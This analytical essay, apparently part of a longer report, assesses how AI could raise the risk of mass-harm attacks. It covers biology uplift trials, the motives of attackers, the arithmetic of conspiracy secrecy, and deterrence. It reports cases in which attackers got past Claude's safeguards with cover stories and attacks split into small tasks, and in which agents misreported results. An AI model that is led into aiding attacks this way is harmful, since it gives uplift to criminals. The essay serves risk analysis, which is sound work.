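Novices with AI can do very well on biology tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts without AI had taken four of the eight problem sets, and the novices with AI outscored them on three of those. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Most participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

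Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

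Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three central tasks, which was the main test. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and even that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

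So few participants succeeded that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The researchers had assumed that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after seeing the data. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit. They put the probability that AI helps at about 86 per cent. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more participants in the AI group than in the internet group reached the step.

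The participants' experience helps explain the contrast with the desk study. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the weeks, the people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped. The models often gave wrong answers about the materials a task needed, and novices can't easily spot such errors. Using AI more did not predict success.

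The trial could overstate or understate what a real attacker could do with AI. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. They also split the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to carry out a whole project. But the participants had only a short course in using AI and could work only during the sessions. The models they used are now more than a year old, which is a long time in this field. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do.

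Developers have given higher figures for the same generation of models. Amodei writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements showed AI "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. In a table of such studies, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. In the trial behind those ratios, people wrote plans, and Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier trials of this kind had only eight to ten participants. A doubling would fall well within the interval that Hong and colleagues found, and a tripling just outside it, so the two sets of results conflict less than they appear to.

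By January 2026 Amodei thought models were approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology, through the whole process of making a biological weapon. No published laboratory trial has tested this with models from 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a desk-based trial that compared the company's new model, Beam, with the existing open-weight model Kimi K3. It concludes that neither gives novices material help with biological weapons. The sample was small, one participant was an outlier, and the difference was not statistically significant. Such a trial can easily fail to find a difference between two models that both help, so the conclusion goes further than the comparison supports. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

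In the model of expected acts, uplift multiplies the ability share. The scarce-ability world has one catastrophe every 125 years. If AI multiplied the ability share there by 1.42, the interval would shorten to about 88 years, and if it multiplied it by 2.62, to about 48 years. This calculation assumes more than the trial showed, since success at one laboratory task is far from the ability to kill thousands. It also leaves out Amodei's fear that a model could help nearly anyone overcome every obstacle, which would multiply the ability share by thousands. A ratio measured on earlier models can't rule that out.

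### Pilots already have the means

If AI made the means of mass harm common, the danger would depend on how many people with the means also had the motive. Airline pilots are a rare test case, because each can kill a hundred or more people on an ordinary working day without new skills, materials or helpers.

Between 1990 and 2025, investigators concluded that a pilot had deliberately crashed an airliner with passengers aboard in three cases that no other government's investigators contested: Royal Air Maroc in 1994 (though a pilots' union disputed the finding), LAM Mozambique in 2013 and Germanwings in 2015. Investigators from different governments disagree about SilkAir in 1997 and EgyptAir in 1999. Three more cases remain unexplained: Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which vanished in 2014, and the China Eastern and Air India crashes. If there were roughly 220,000 airline pilots on average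 over those 36 years, they worked about 8 million pilot-years.

| Crashes that count as deliberate | Number | One per |
|---|---|---|
| Only findings that no other government contested | 3 | 2.7 million pilot-years |
| Also the cases on which governments disagree | 5 | 1.6 million pilot-years |
| Also the unexplained cases | 8 | 1 million pilot-years |

The last row is almost certainly too high, since it counts every unexplained crash as deliberate. If there were half as many pilots as assumed, all the rates would double.

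For any one pilot this risk is tiny, and passengers are right not to worry about it. But if all 8 billion people on Earth had a pilot's power and misused it at the same rate as pilots, there would be between 3,000 and 8,000 such acts a year.

The rate among the general public could be much higher than the rate among pilots. Pilots have well-paid careers, airlines and regulators examine their health, and colleagues watch them at work, although the Germanwings co-pilot still hid his illness from his employer. Completed crashes also undercount attempts, because a second pilot can intervene. But the rate for catastrophic misuse could also be much lower. A pilot who crashes an airliner may mainly want to die, and the passengers die because they are aboard. Someone willing to do that might never set out to kill thousands of strangers. The calculation therefore gives little more than a sense of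 scale.

Nearly all pilots and heavy-truck drivers have the power to kill many people and never want to use it. This counts against the idea that people are safe only because the means of mass harm are scarce.

### Attackers seldom choose the deadliest method

Even people who have decided to kill usually pass over deadlier options. In *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, Branwen notes that only about 35 per cent of the attacks in one large database injured anybody, although simple and much deadlier methods have always existed. One group might choose badly out of stupidity or fanaticism, but when nearly all groups do so for a century or more, he argues, killing people is probably not their main goal.

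Branwen also doubts the usual alternative, that terrorists want publicity and need spectacular attacks to get it. The anthrax letters of 2001 were not a spectacle, yet they killed five people and frightened Americans for weeks. He therefore prefers the social explanation, that members of terrorist groups enjoy plotting together.

The political scientist Max Abrahms examined 28 terrorist groups in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006) and found that they had attained only 7 per cent of their stated policy objectives. In *What Terrorists Really Want* (2008), he argued that many people join such groups for friendship and belonging, which would explain why the groups keep going when their methods fail and sometimes after their original cause has disappeared. Someone who joins for company has little use for a weapon he could build alone.

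Neither argument establishes what any particular attacker wants. A method that looks easy to an essayist may not occur to an angry 19-year-old, and ambitious plots give the police more time to find them, so the attacks that happen partly reflect which plots went undetected. The social explanation also doesn't cover everyone. Aum Shinrikyo's members had plenty of company, and the group still tried for years to kill as many people as it could.

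Imitation probably matters as well. Amodei observes that serial killing was common in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, and later declined while mass shootings became more common. No new technology caused the change. Murderers seem to have copied one another. If so, a new and deadlier method could go unused for years, then become popular after one person used it.

### Attackers who have used chatbots

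Some attackers already use AI, and so far they have used it for familiar kinds of violence. Mother Jones describes four cases that are public:

- In January 2025 a suicidal military veteran blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives and about evading surveillance.
- In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. Chat logs indicate that the alleged attacker had asked ChatGPT when the student union would be busiest, and had asked about his gun minutes before the shooting.
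- In May 2025 a teenage boy stabbed three girls at his school in Finland after nearly four months of preparation, during which he made hundreds of ChatGPT queries.
- In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier over conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police. It found a second account only after the attack.

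None of these attackers killed more people than others had killed without AI. Most of the information was the kind a search engine would have found, and OpenAI said this about the Las Vegas case. The cases show that attackers used AI but don't establish uplift. They also came to light because an attack took place, so we can't tell from them how many people asked a chatbot similar questions and then did nothing.

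Specialists who assess threats of violence are more concerned about motive. One described to Mother Jones half a dozen recent cases in which insecure people felt powerful after getting technical advice from a chatbot. He added that chatbots "can be really good at the care and feeding of a delusion". Another sensibly cautioned that individual examples don't prove that the technology causes violence, because attackers have many influences. But Amodei treats motive as fixed while AI raises ability, and if chatbots also feed grievances, both motive and ability would rise.

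### Whether bad actors have the patience

Amodei suggests that the best objection to his argument is one he has rarely seen raised. Even if AI can in principle help with a biological attack, the people who would gain most from that help may not want it. Most lone attackers are disturbed, and their behaviour is hard to predict. A disease might infect the attacker. It also doesn't suit the military fantasies that many violent people have, and it is hard to aim at the particular people they hate. The work might take months even with an AI explaining every step, and most lone attackers lack the patience for that.

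Much of the evidence fits this objection. Woo Bum-kon started killing after arguing with his girlfriend and getting drunk. The people who have turned to chatbots for help with violence chose guns, knives and explosives. The rates of deliberate crashes by pilots fit too, because crashing an airliner takes minutes and no preparation, so it may attract people who would never finish a long project.

Amodei accepts that society may get lucky in this way but calls it "very flimsy protection". The motives of disturbed people can change for any reason or none. Ideological terrorists do have patience, as the hijackers of 11 September showed, and somebody who wants to kill as many people as possible will sooner or later consider a biological attack. Advances in biology might eventually allow attacks on people of a particular ancestry, which would give some attackers a motive they now lack. He would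 bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible. But over a few years and millions of people, he sees a serious risk of a major attack that could cause millions of casualties.

He is right that a rare motive has to appear only once, but he gives no figures for how long that takes, which matters a great deal. If only one person in a hundred million would ever go through with an act of mass harm, there would be 80 such people among the world's 8 billion, and most of them might be caught, fall ill or lose interest.

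The argument about patience is also weaker than it looks, because how much patience an attacker needs depends partly on how much of the work he has to do himself. The Finnish schoolboy kept up his preparations for nearly four months with a chatbot that could only answer questions. He would have needed much less patience if an AI agent had done the planning and ordering, and eventually run laboratory equipment. So far, an attacker has needed either years of training or other people to do that work.

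## Why secret groups stay small

Someone who can't carry out a mass killing alone can look for accomplices. Companies and armies routinely recruit people to do what one person can't, but this is much harder for a secret group, because each new member who helps with the work also learns something that could send the others to prison.

### Building a group in secret

A plotter can't do most of what an ordinary employer does to hire and manage staff: advertise a job, check references, train new people during working hours, pay them through a bank and hold a meeting when something goes wrong.

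Trying to recruit someone can expose a plot. To find out whether a person would help kill thousands of people, the plotter eventually has to reveal something incriminating, and anyone who refuses could report it. Plotters therefore prefer people they already trust. The psychiatrist Marc Sageman studied the biographies of 172 members of al-Qaeda and related groups for *Understanding Terror Networks* (2004) and found that most had joined through friends or relatives. Recruiting this way keeps strangers out, but it also makes specialists hard to find, because few people have a friend who is both a violent extremist and a good microbiologist.

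Vetting takes time, and a patient informer can get through it. In 1993 a group in New York planned to bomb the United Nations headquarters and two road tunnels. One of its trusted members, Emad Salem, was working for the FBI and recorded the group's conversations. Agents arrested the plotters that June as they mixed explosives in a garage the FBI was watching.

Secret groups need a place to train where nobody will notice. Payments leave records and cause quarrels, and a shortage of money leads to mistakes. The FBI caught Mohammed Salameh, one of the men who bombed the World Trade Center in February 1993, when he went back to claim the deposit on the rental van that had carried the bomb.

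The plotter also has to direct people who are in hiding, which means sending messages that the police might read. He can avoid some of these risks by trusting almost nobody, as Aum Shinrikyo's leaders did, but then a handful of people have to do everything.

### The arithmetic of betrayal

Suppose each recruit has a 10 per cent chance of exposing the plot before the attack, by confessing, boasting or making a mistake, and that these chances are independent. If *q* is the risk from each recruit and *n* is the number of recruits, then:

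*Chance that the plot stays secret = (1 − q)^n*

The plot's probability of survival is 0.59 with five recruits, 0.12 with 20, and 0.005 (about one in 200) with 50. Exposure becomes more likely than not at the seventh recruit.

People who refuse to join a plot also add to the risk of exposure. If one person in four agrees to help, the plotter has to approach 80 people to find 20 recruits. If each of the 60 who refuse has a 1 per cent chance of going to the police, the plot's chance of survival falls from 0.12 to about 0.07.

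The formula also gives the group size that maximises expected harm. Suppose every recruit adds the same amount of harm to a successful attack. The expected harm is then proportional to *n* × (1 − *q*)^*n*, which is largest when *n* is about 1/*q*, or nine or ten recruits at a 10 per cent risk. A group of 50 would do five times as much harm as a group of ten if it attacked, but it would get that far so rarely that its expected harm is less than a tenth as large. Secret groups therefore tend to stay small, because plotters who understand this stop recruiting early and the rest probably get caught.

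Some projects need more people than the best size for a secret group. If a weapon takes 50 specialists to build, a group of ten can't build it, however well it keeps its secret.

The assumption of independence ignores ties between recruits. Brothers tend to be loyal or disloyal together, as do people who share a belief, so some groups leak much less than others. The last column of the table shows the effect when each recruit has a 2 per cent risk in half of the groups and an 18 per cent risk in the other half, which keeps the average at 10 per cent.

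| Recruits | Every recruit has a 2% risk | Every recruit has a 10% risk | Half the groups have a 2% risk per recruit, half 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.005 | 0.18 |

A group of 50 survives about 35 times as often in the last column as in the previous one, although the average recruit is no more trustworthy. Nearly all the surviving groups are close-knit. An estimate based on the average recruit would therefore badly understate the danger from large plots.

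Relatives can also expose a plotter. Theodore Kaczynski recruited nobody, but the FBI found him because his brother recognised the ideas in a manifesto Kaczynski had sent to newspapers.

If a secret group's recruiter is an informer, everyone he brings in is exposed at once, however loyal they are. A plotter can limit the damage by telling each member only what they need to know, but members who don't know the plan can't correct it when something changes.

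### How often people give secrets away

The 10 per cent figure is an invention. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate a real one. He wanted to show that the large conspiracies some people believe in, such as a faked moon landing, would have come to light long ago. His model gives the probability *L* that one of *N* conspirators has exposed the secret within *t* years:

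*L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N*

Here *p* is each conspirator's chance of giving the secret away in a given year, on purpose or by accident, and φ is the chance that at least one of them does. The model uses φ as the yearly rate of leaks, and a single leak ends the conspiracy.

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that were exposed. He assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it was.

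| Case | People assumed to be involved | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

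Even at the lowest of these rates, a moon-landing hoax that included all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure in under four years. To keep the risk below 5 per cent for ten years, a conspiracy could have no more than 1,257 members.

Because φ is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so the formula oddly implies that even a conspiracy of everyone on Earth would take three years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure. This limit hardly matters for small groups, where φ is close to *N* × *p*.

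Another problem led to a published correction. The original equation was valid only if the number of conspirators stayed the same. Where they died off over time, the graphs showed the probability of exposure rising and then falling, which is impossible for a cumulative probability. As Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects, "You can't make a conspiracy secret again!" In Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, the rate is added up over the whole period instead:

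*L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(t)dt), integrated from 0 to t*

The results for constant numbers, including the main conclusions, still stand. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* later used the corrected version.

The data are a bigger weakness than the calculus. Robbins points out that there are only three cases, all from large American institutions, and that the numbers of people involved are guesses. The PRISM figure is the agency's entire staff, though perhaps only hundreds or tens knew about the programme. Grimes deliberately chose high numbers because they give a low leak rate, which makes secrets look easier to keep. That makes sense for his argument about the moon landing, but it makes the rate almost useless for estimating how often people really talk.

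Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, adds that the sample contains only secrets that came out. Nobody can count the ones that didn't, so the true leak rate could also be lower. He reports an objection from the philosopher M Dentith, too, that none of the three whistle-blowers was a conspirator. Edward Snowden, for example, found out about the surveillance and exposed it. Hagen thinks Grimes could fairly answer that all three worked inside the institutions concerned. (Hagen's own aim is to stop people from dismissing conspiracy theories out of hand. One can accept his points about the data without sharing it.)

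The published rates produce strange results when applied to a violent plot. Twenty people planning an attack for two years would have about a 1 in 6,100 chance of giving themselves away at the lowest rate and about a 1 per cent chance at the highest. These results depend almost entirely on how many people knew each secret, a number nobody has. If only 30 people knew about PRISM, the leak rate calculated from it would be a thousand times higher, and the same 20 plotters would have a 15 per cent chance of exposure.

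The situations also differ. An employee of the National Security Agency who kept quiet was obeying the law, and American prosecutors charged Snowden with crimes for talking. In a plot to kill people, the law punishes those who take part and protects those who report it. Police also look for such plots, and Grimes explicitly left out discovery by outsiders. These differences should make violent plots easier to expose, but their members chose to join, often out of conviction, and need to keep the secret only until the attack. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's more general point that many conspiracies succeed with temporary secrecy. Twenty plotters are probably worse at keeping a secret than 20 civil servants, but we can't estimate by how much from the three scandals.

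### The terrorist's dilemma

Even a group that nobody betrays has to control its own members. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro argues in *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013) that many covert organisations struggle to do this because their members don't all want the same thing as their leaders. Some steal, some avoid danger, and others are more violent than the leaders think wise. A company would deal with such people through supervision, accounts and, if necessary, the courts. Terrorist leaders can't sue anyone, so they rely heavily on reports, receipts and written orders, all of which help any police who find them. Leaders therefore usually have to trade control against security.

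American forces captured many of al-Qaeda's internal papers, which show its leaders choosing control even in petty matters. In one letter, Mohammed Atef, the organisation's military chief, reprimanded a subordinate who had received 75,000 rupees for a family trip to Egypt, spent 40,000 on the tickets and kept the rest without handing in a receipt.

Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq suffered more from its record-keeping. In 2007 American troops raided a camp near Sinjar and found personnel records for several hundred foreign fighters. Many of the forms gave the recruit's name, home town and telephone contacts, the person who had arranged his journey, and whether he had come to fight or to be a suicide bomber. A commander receiving strangers from a dozen or more countries needed this information to check who they were and assign them work, but his enemies could use the same files to trace the recruiting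 network.

Leaders can keep fewer records, but they must then accept more theft and disobedience, or work only with people who need little supervision. Kinship and shared belief help too, since people who share the leader's aims need fewer orders. But a large project that needs many kinds of specialist can't rely on a few like-minded friends, so Shapiro's dilemma gets worse as the task gets more complicated.

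### How the plotters of 11 September managed it

The 11 September attacks are the most obvious counterexample. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed brought the idea to Osama bin Laden in 1996, and bin Laden approved a version of it in late 1998 or early 1999. Nineteen hijackers and a number of planners kept the secret well enough for more than two years. If each recruit carried a 10 per cent risk of exposing the plot, one with 19 recruits would have about a 14 per cent chance of surviving that long.

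The US government's 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that the whole operation cost $400,000 to $500,000. It needed no rare materials. The hijackers seized commercial airliners, and their pilots had trained at commercial flight schools. Unlike most plotters, al-Qaeda also had a country, Afghanistan, where it could operate openly. Thousands of men passed through its camps there, so its leaders could watch recruits for months and choose a few, without approaching strangers who might report them.

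Only four of the 19 September 11 hijackers were pilots, and three of those came from one circle of friends in Hamburg. The other 15 were there mainly to overpower crews and passengers. Most of them reached the United States between April and June 2001, which left only a few months for them to make a mistake there, and they learned the details of the plan late. Mohamed Atta, who led the group, traveled to Spain that July to go over the plan in person with his al-Qaeda contact.

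Even so, parts of the plot leaked. By early 2000 the CIA had linked two of the future hijackers to al-Qaeda, but they didn't go on a watchlist until late August 2001. That month an immigration officer in Orlando refused to let in another recruit while Atta was waiting for him at the airport. Also that month, a flight school's suspicions led to the arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda trainee. One man who already had an American visa dropped out after going home to his family, and apparently nobody who heard about it raised the alarm.

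The plotters were well organised and very lucky. Their success shows that a leak exposes a plot only if somebody receives the information, understands it and acts in time. It doesn't prove that each recruit was unusually safe, because one plot in seven (14 per cent) would succeed anyway.

### What AI agents replace

AI agents could weaken this restraint because they supply labour without adding people who might talk. In the invented example, a plot with 50 recruits stays secret with probability 0.005. If agents did the work of 45 of them, the remaining five would keep the secret with probability 0.59, which is more than a hundred times higher. The company that runs the agents might also catch the plotter, but even if it had a 50% chance of doing so, the plot would survive with probability 0.30.

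Most of the public evidence comes from cybercrime, and much of that from one company, Anthropic. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who stole data from organisations and threatened to publish it unless they paid. In one month the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent that can write and run programs. The agent searched for vulnerable systems, helped break into them, sorted the stolen files, worked out how much each victim could afford and drafted the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

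Anthropic concludes that with AI "a single operator can achieve the impact of an entire cybercriminal team". The criminal had to supply working methods and a cover story about authorised security testing, so he evidently knew something about hacking. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, made a narrower claim in an interview with The Verge, quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. He said that one *sophisticated* person could now do what would have taken a team of such people. His claim describes a saving in labour and doesn't show that a beginner could have done the same.

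The second case involved more automation and a larger organisation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. In September 2025 the group was using Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and it broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example the agents worked for one to four hours, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

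People still chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Subordinates who wanted to please Aum Shinrikyo's leader misled him, and a plotter who relies on AI agents can also receive false reports, even when no one has a motive to mislead him.

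The operators got past Claude's safety training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Human plotters also divide up knowledge, but people can compare notes or grow suspicious over time. Here the deception worked until the attack had gone on long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection systems.

Outsiders doubted parts of this account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers were getting so much more out of these models than everyone else. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces for other defenders to check. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent also measures only how much of the effort was automated, and a two-minute decision about whom to attack may matter more than four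 hours of scanning. GTG-1002 was a well-funded professional team, so the case doesn't show what one person could do.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a better example of that. In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The activist targeted 42 organisations, broke into at least 14, and built a search service that let anyone look up the personal details of people linked to a political movement. The campaign lasted a month and used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, which made the activity look like theirs.

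This report includes technical traces for several cases, and Microsoft had already described part of another, a Russian espionage operation. But Anthropic chose the cases and says they aren't typical. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeats the claims without independent verification. It is also hard to tell from a company's records whether one person or three are using an account. These cases are evidence that such crime happens, but it would be inappropriate to read them as a measure of how common it is.

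People do much the same jobs in the newer cases as in the older ones. Anthropic finds that they still choose targets, review results and decide how to make money from them. It also warns that more AI autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more harm, since people directed every step of several of the worst break-ins. From 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concludes that the most dangerous users now stand out for how well they orchestrate AI systems rather than for technical skill, which would mean that the scarce ability is becoming something like management.

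One person can supervise many AI agents on legitimate work. When Jarred Sumner ported Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, in July 2026, one engineer supervised about 50 agent workflows. A port suits agents unusually well because the existing program shows what the new version should do. Someone planning a crime for the first time has no such reference for checking the work. Large numbers of agents can also coordinate with each other, as they did in the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites that attack as a case of misalignment.

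AI agents ease Shapiro's dilemma but don't remove it. They don't steal travel money or call their families, so a plotter needs no receipts from them. But they work from written instructions, and GTG-1002's agents kept detailed files on every stage of the campaign. When the agents run on a company's servers, the company can see much of this too. It then poses the same risk as a recruit who knows nearly everything, and in these cases it did inform the authorities. A plotter who runs an open-weight model on his own computers avoids that risk, but the files are still there if the police seize the machines.

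### Physical work still needs people

All of these crimes took place on computers, and Anthropic reports no deaths from any of them. Agents can do research, write software, send messages and keep accounts, but they can't yet carry a box across a city or overpower a flight crew.

How many people AI agents could replace in a plot depends on how much of the work is physical. In the 11 September plot, agents could have compared flight schools, booked tickets and handled some of the planning. They couldn't have replaced any of the 19 men on the aircraft, so the risk that one of those men would betray the plot would have been the same. Agents could replace far more of the people in a plot that consists mostly of design and calculation. Laboratory work falls in between, because an agent can plan an experiment and order supplies, but somebody has to handle the materials, and staff at a supplier or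 hired laboratory may ask what the materials are for.

A plotter can sometimes get physical help from people who don't know what they are doing. In February 2017 two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. Both said they thought they were taking part in a prank for a video show. Police arrested them within days, but four North Koreans suspected of organising the murder had left the country on the day it happened. An AI agent could hire and instruct such helpers remotely, and they couldn't betray a plan they didn't know about. But the Kuala Lumpur deception took a state's agents to set up, and it killed one person. A larger attack would need more helpers doing stranger things, and any of them might become suspicious.

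## How the threat of punishment deters, and whom it cannot reach

A plotter fears informers because they can lead to his arrest and punishment. The same fear of punishment stops many people before they recruit anyone. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974, first published in 1968) presents a simple economic model, which assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from any other use of his time and resources. In this model, criminals have the same basic motivation as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

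In its simplest form, the model is one inequality. A person offends if:

*B > p × L*

Here *B* is the benefit of the crime to him, *p* is the probability of punishment, and *L* is the loss that punishment would impose. Suppose the crime is worth 100 to him and punishment would impose a loss of 500. If the chance of punishment is 50 per cent, his expected loss is 250, so the threat deters him. If the chance is 10 per cent, his expected loss is only 50, and he commits the crime. To deter him at that probability, the punishment would have to impose a loss of more than 1,000.

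Becker's full version allows for attitudes to risk:

*Expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)*

*Y* is the offender's income from the crime, *f* is the punishment converted into money, and *U* is the value he puts on an amount of money. The inequality describes the special case of someone who cares only about the average outcome. For him, a 1 per cent rise in the probability of punishment deters exactly as much as a 1 per cent rise in its severity. A person who likes taking risks responds more to probability, and a cautious person responds more to severity.

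Police and courts are expensive, so the model implies that if offenders cared only about average outcomes, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and punish those few extremely harshly. Becker thinks this partly explains why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh sentences with a low chance of conviction. But the policy works only if *L* can grow without limit, and there is a limit to what any person can lose.

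The authorities can punish an offender severely only if they can identify, find and overpower him, and if he has something to lose. The first three conditions determine *p* and the fourth determines *L*. A modern state usually meets these conditions with police and prisons, although societies without a state have also punished dangerous people. Because the model multiplies *p* by *L*, the threat fails if either is close to zero, even if the other is large.

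### Threats and prison walls

Deterrence works through that calculation and incapacitation bypasses it, but statistics on crime make the two hard to separate. If a state locks up more people and its crime rate falls, the threat of prison may have deterred others, or the people locked up may have been the ones committing the crimes. The criminologist Nagin, in *Deterrence*, rejects many older studies partly for this reason. He also considers a third possible effect, that serving time might make people less likely to reoffend. His reviews of the evidence found that, compared with punishments such as probation, prison leaves reoffending unchanged or makes it slightly more common.

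Incapacitation is much less useful against a catastrophic act than against burglary, because it usually starts after the first offence. A burglar gives the police many chances to catch him. Stigler (1974) points out in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that if the chance of detection is *p* for each offence, the chance of at least one conviction in *n* offences is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 10 per cent, a burglar who breaks into 20 houses has an 88 per cent chance of being convicted. Stigler concludes that criminals have a strong incentive to commit a few large crimes instead of many small ones. Someone planning a single massacre of thousands is the extreme case, because locking him up prevents it only if the police find him while he is still preparing.

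### Why certainty matters more than severity

Criminologists have believed since the eighteenth century that certain punishment deters better than severe punishment. In a 2013 review, Nagin narrowed this claim to the certainty of arrest. Nearly all the good evidence concerns the chance of arrest, and it doesn't show that making prison more certain *after* an arrest has the same effect. An arrest can harm a person by itself, because family, friends and employers find out, whatever a court decides later.

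Police seem to deter mainly by being visible. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. Robberies rose sharply, while fraud, which street patrols do little to prevent, rose less. In a later randomised experiment, roughly doubling patrols in high-crime areas cut calls to the police about crime by 6 to 13 per cent.

The number of police also affects murder, the most serious crime. Chalfin and McCrary (2015), in *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?*, used data on American cities from 1960 to 2010 and corrected for errors in the official counts of officers. They estimated that a 1 per cent increase in police reduces murders by 0.67 per cent, with a confidence interval from 0.19 to 1.15. Some of that reduction probably comes from incapacitation rather than deterrence, since extra officers also make arrests.

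A Danish study better isolates the effect of the chance of capture. In *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders*, Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021) examined what happened when Denmark began adding many more offenders to its DNA database. Registration doesn't lengthen offenders' sentences, but it makes them easier to identify if they reoffend. It reduced reoffending within a year by up to 42 per cent.

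Longer sentences have had much less effect. Offenders in Florida face far harsher courts from their eighteenth birthday, yet researchers found little or no sudden drop in arrests at that age. In Richmond, Virginia, longer sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. California's "Three Strikes" law, which threatened repeat offenders with 25 years to life, looked more successful. In one study, people with two strikes had arrest rates roughly 15 to 20 per cent lower than similar people with one.

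Roodman obtained the data behind that study for *Deterrence Is De Minimis* (2017) and came to doubt its findings. The people with two strikes had fewer earlier arrests (7.57 on average, against 8.53), and nearly all the difference afterwards was in drug crimes. It would be odd if the prospect of life in prison deterred drug dealing but not theft. He also reanalysed a study of longer sentences for gun crimes, and its one positive result faded when he used more complete data.

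The next table compares the estimates. The figure for prison population comes from the summary of earlier research in *More cops, fewer prisoners?*

| What rises by 1 per cent | Estimated fall in crime | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection, Denmark | More than 2 per cent | Anker and colleagues |
| Number of police, US cities | 0.67 per cent (murder only) | Chalfin and McCrary |
| Sentence awaiting freed prisoners who reoffend, Italy | 0.74 per cent | Roodman |
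| Sentence under Three Strikes, California | 0.12 per cent | Roodman, who doubts it |
| Sentence for gun robbery, US states | About 0.1 per cent | Roodman, who doubts it |
| Prison population, US | At most 0.1 to 0.2 per cent | *More cops, fewer prisoners?* |

The Italian figure is an exception to the pattern. In August 2006 Italy freed about 22,000 prisoners early and warned them that anyone who committed another serious crime within five years would serve the rest of the old sentence on top of the new one. Those with more time left to serve reoffended less. They had also spent less time in overcrowded prisons, which could explain part of the difference, but Roodman's best guess is that the threat explains most of it. If he is right, harsher punishment can deter when the threat is personal and definite.

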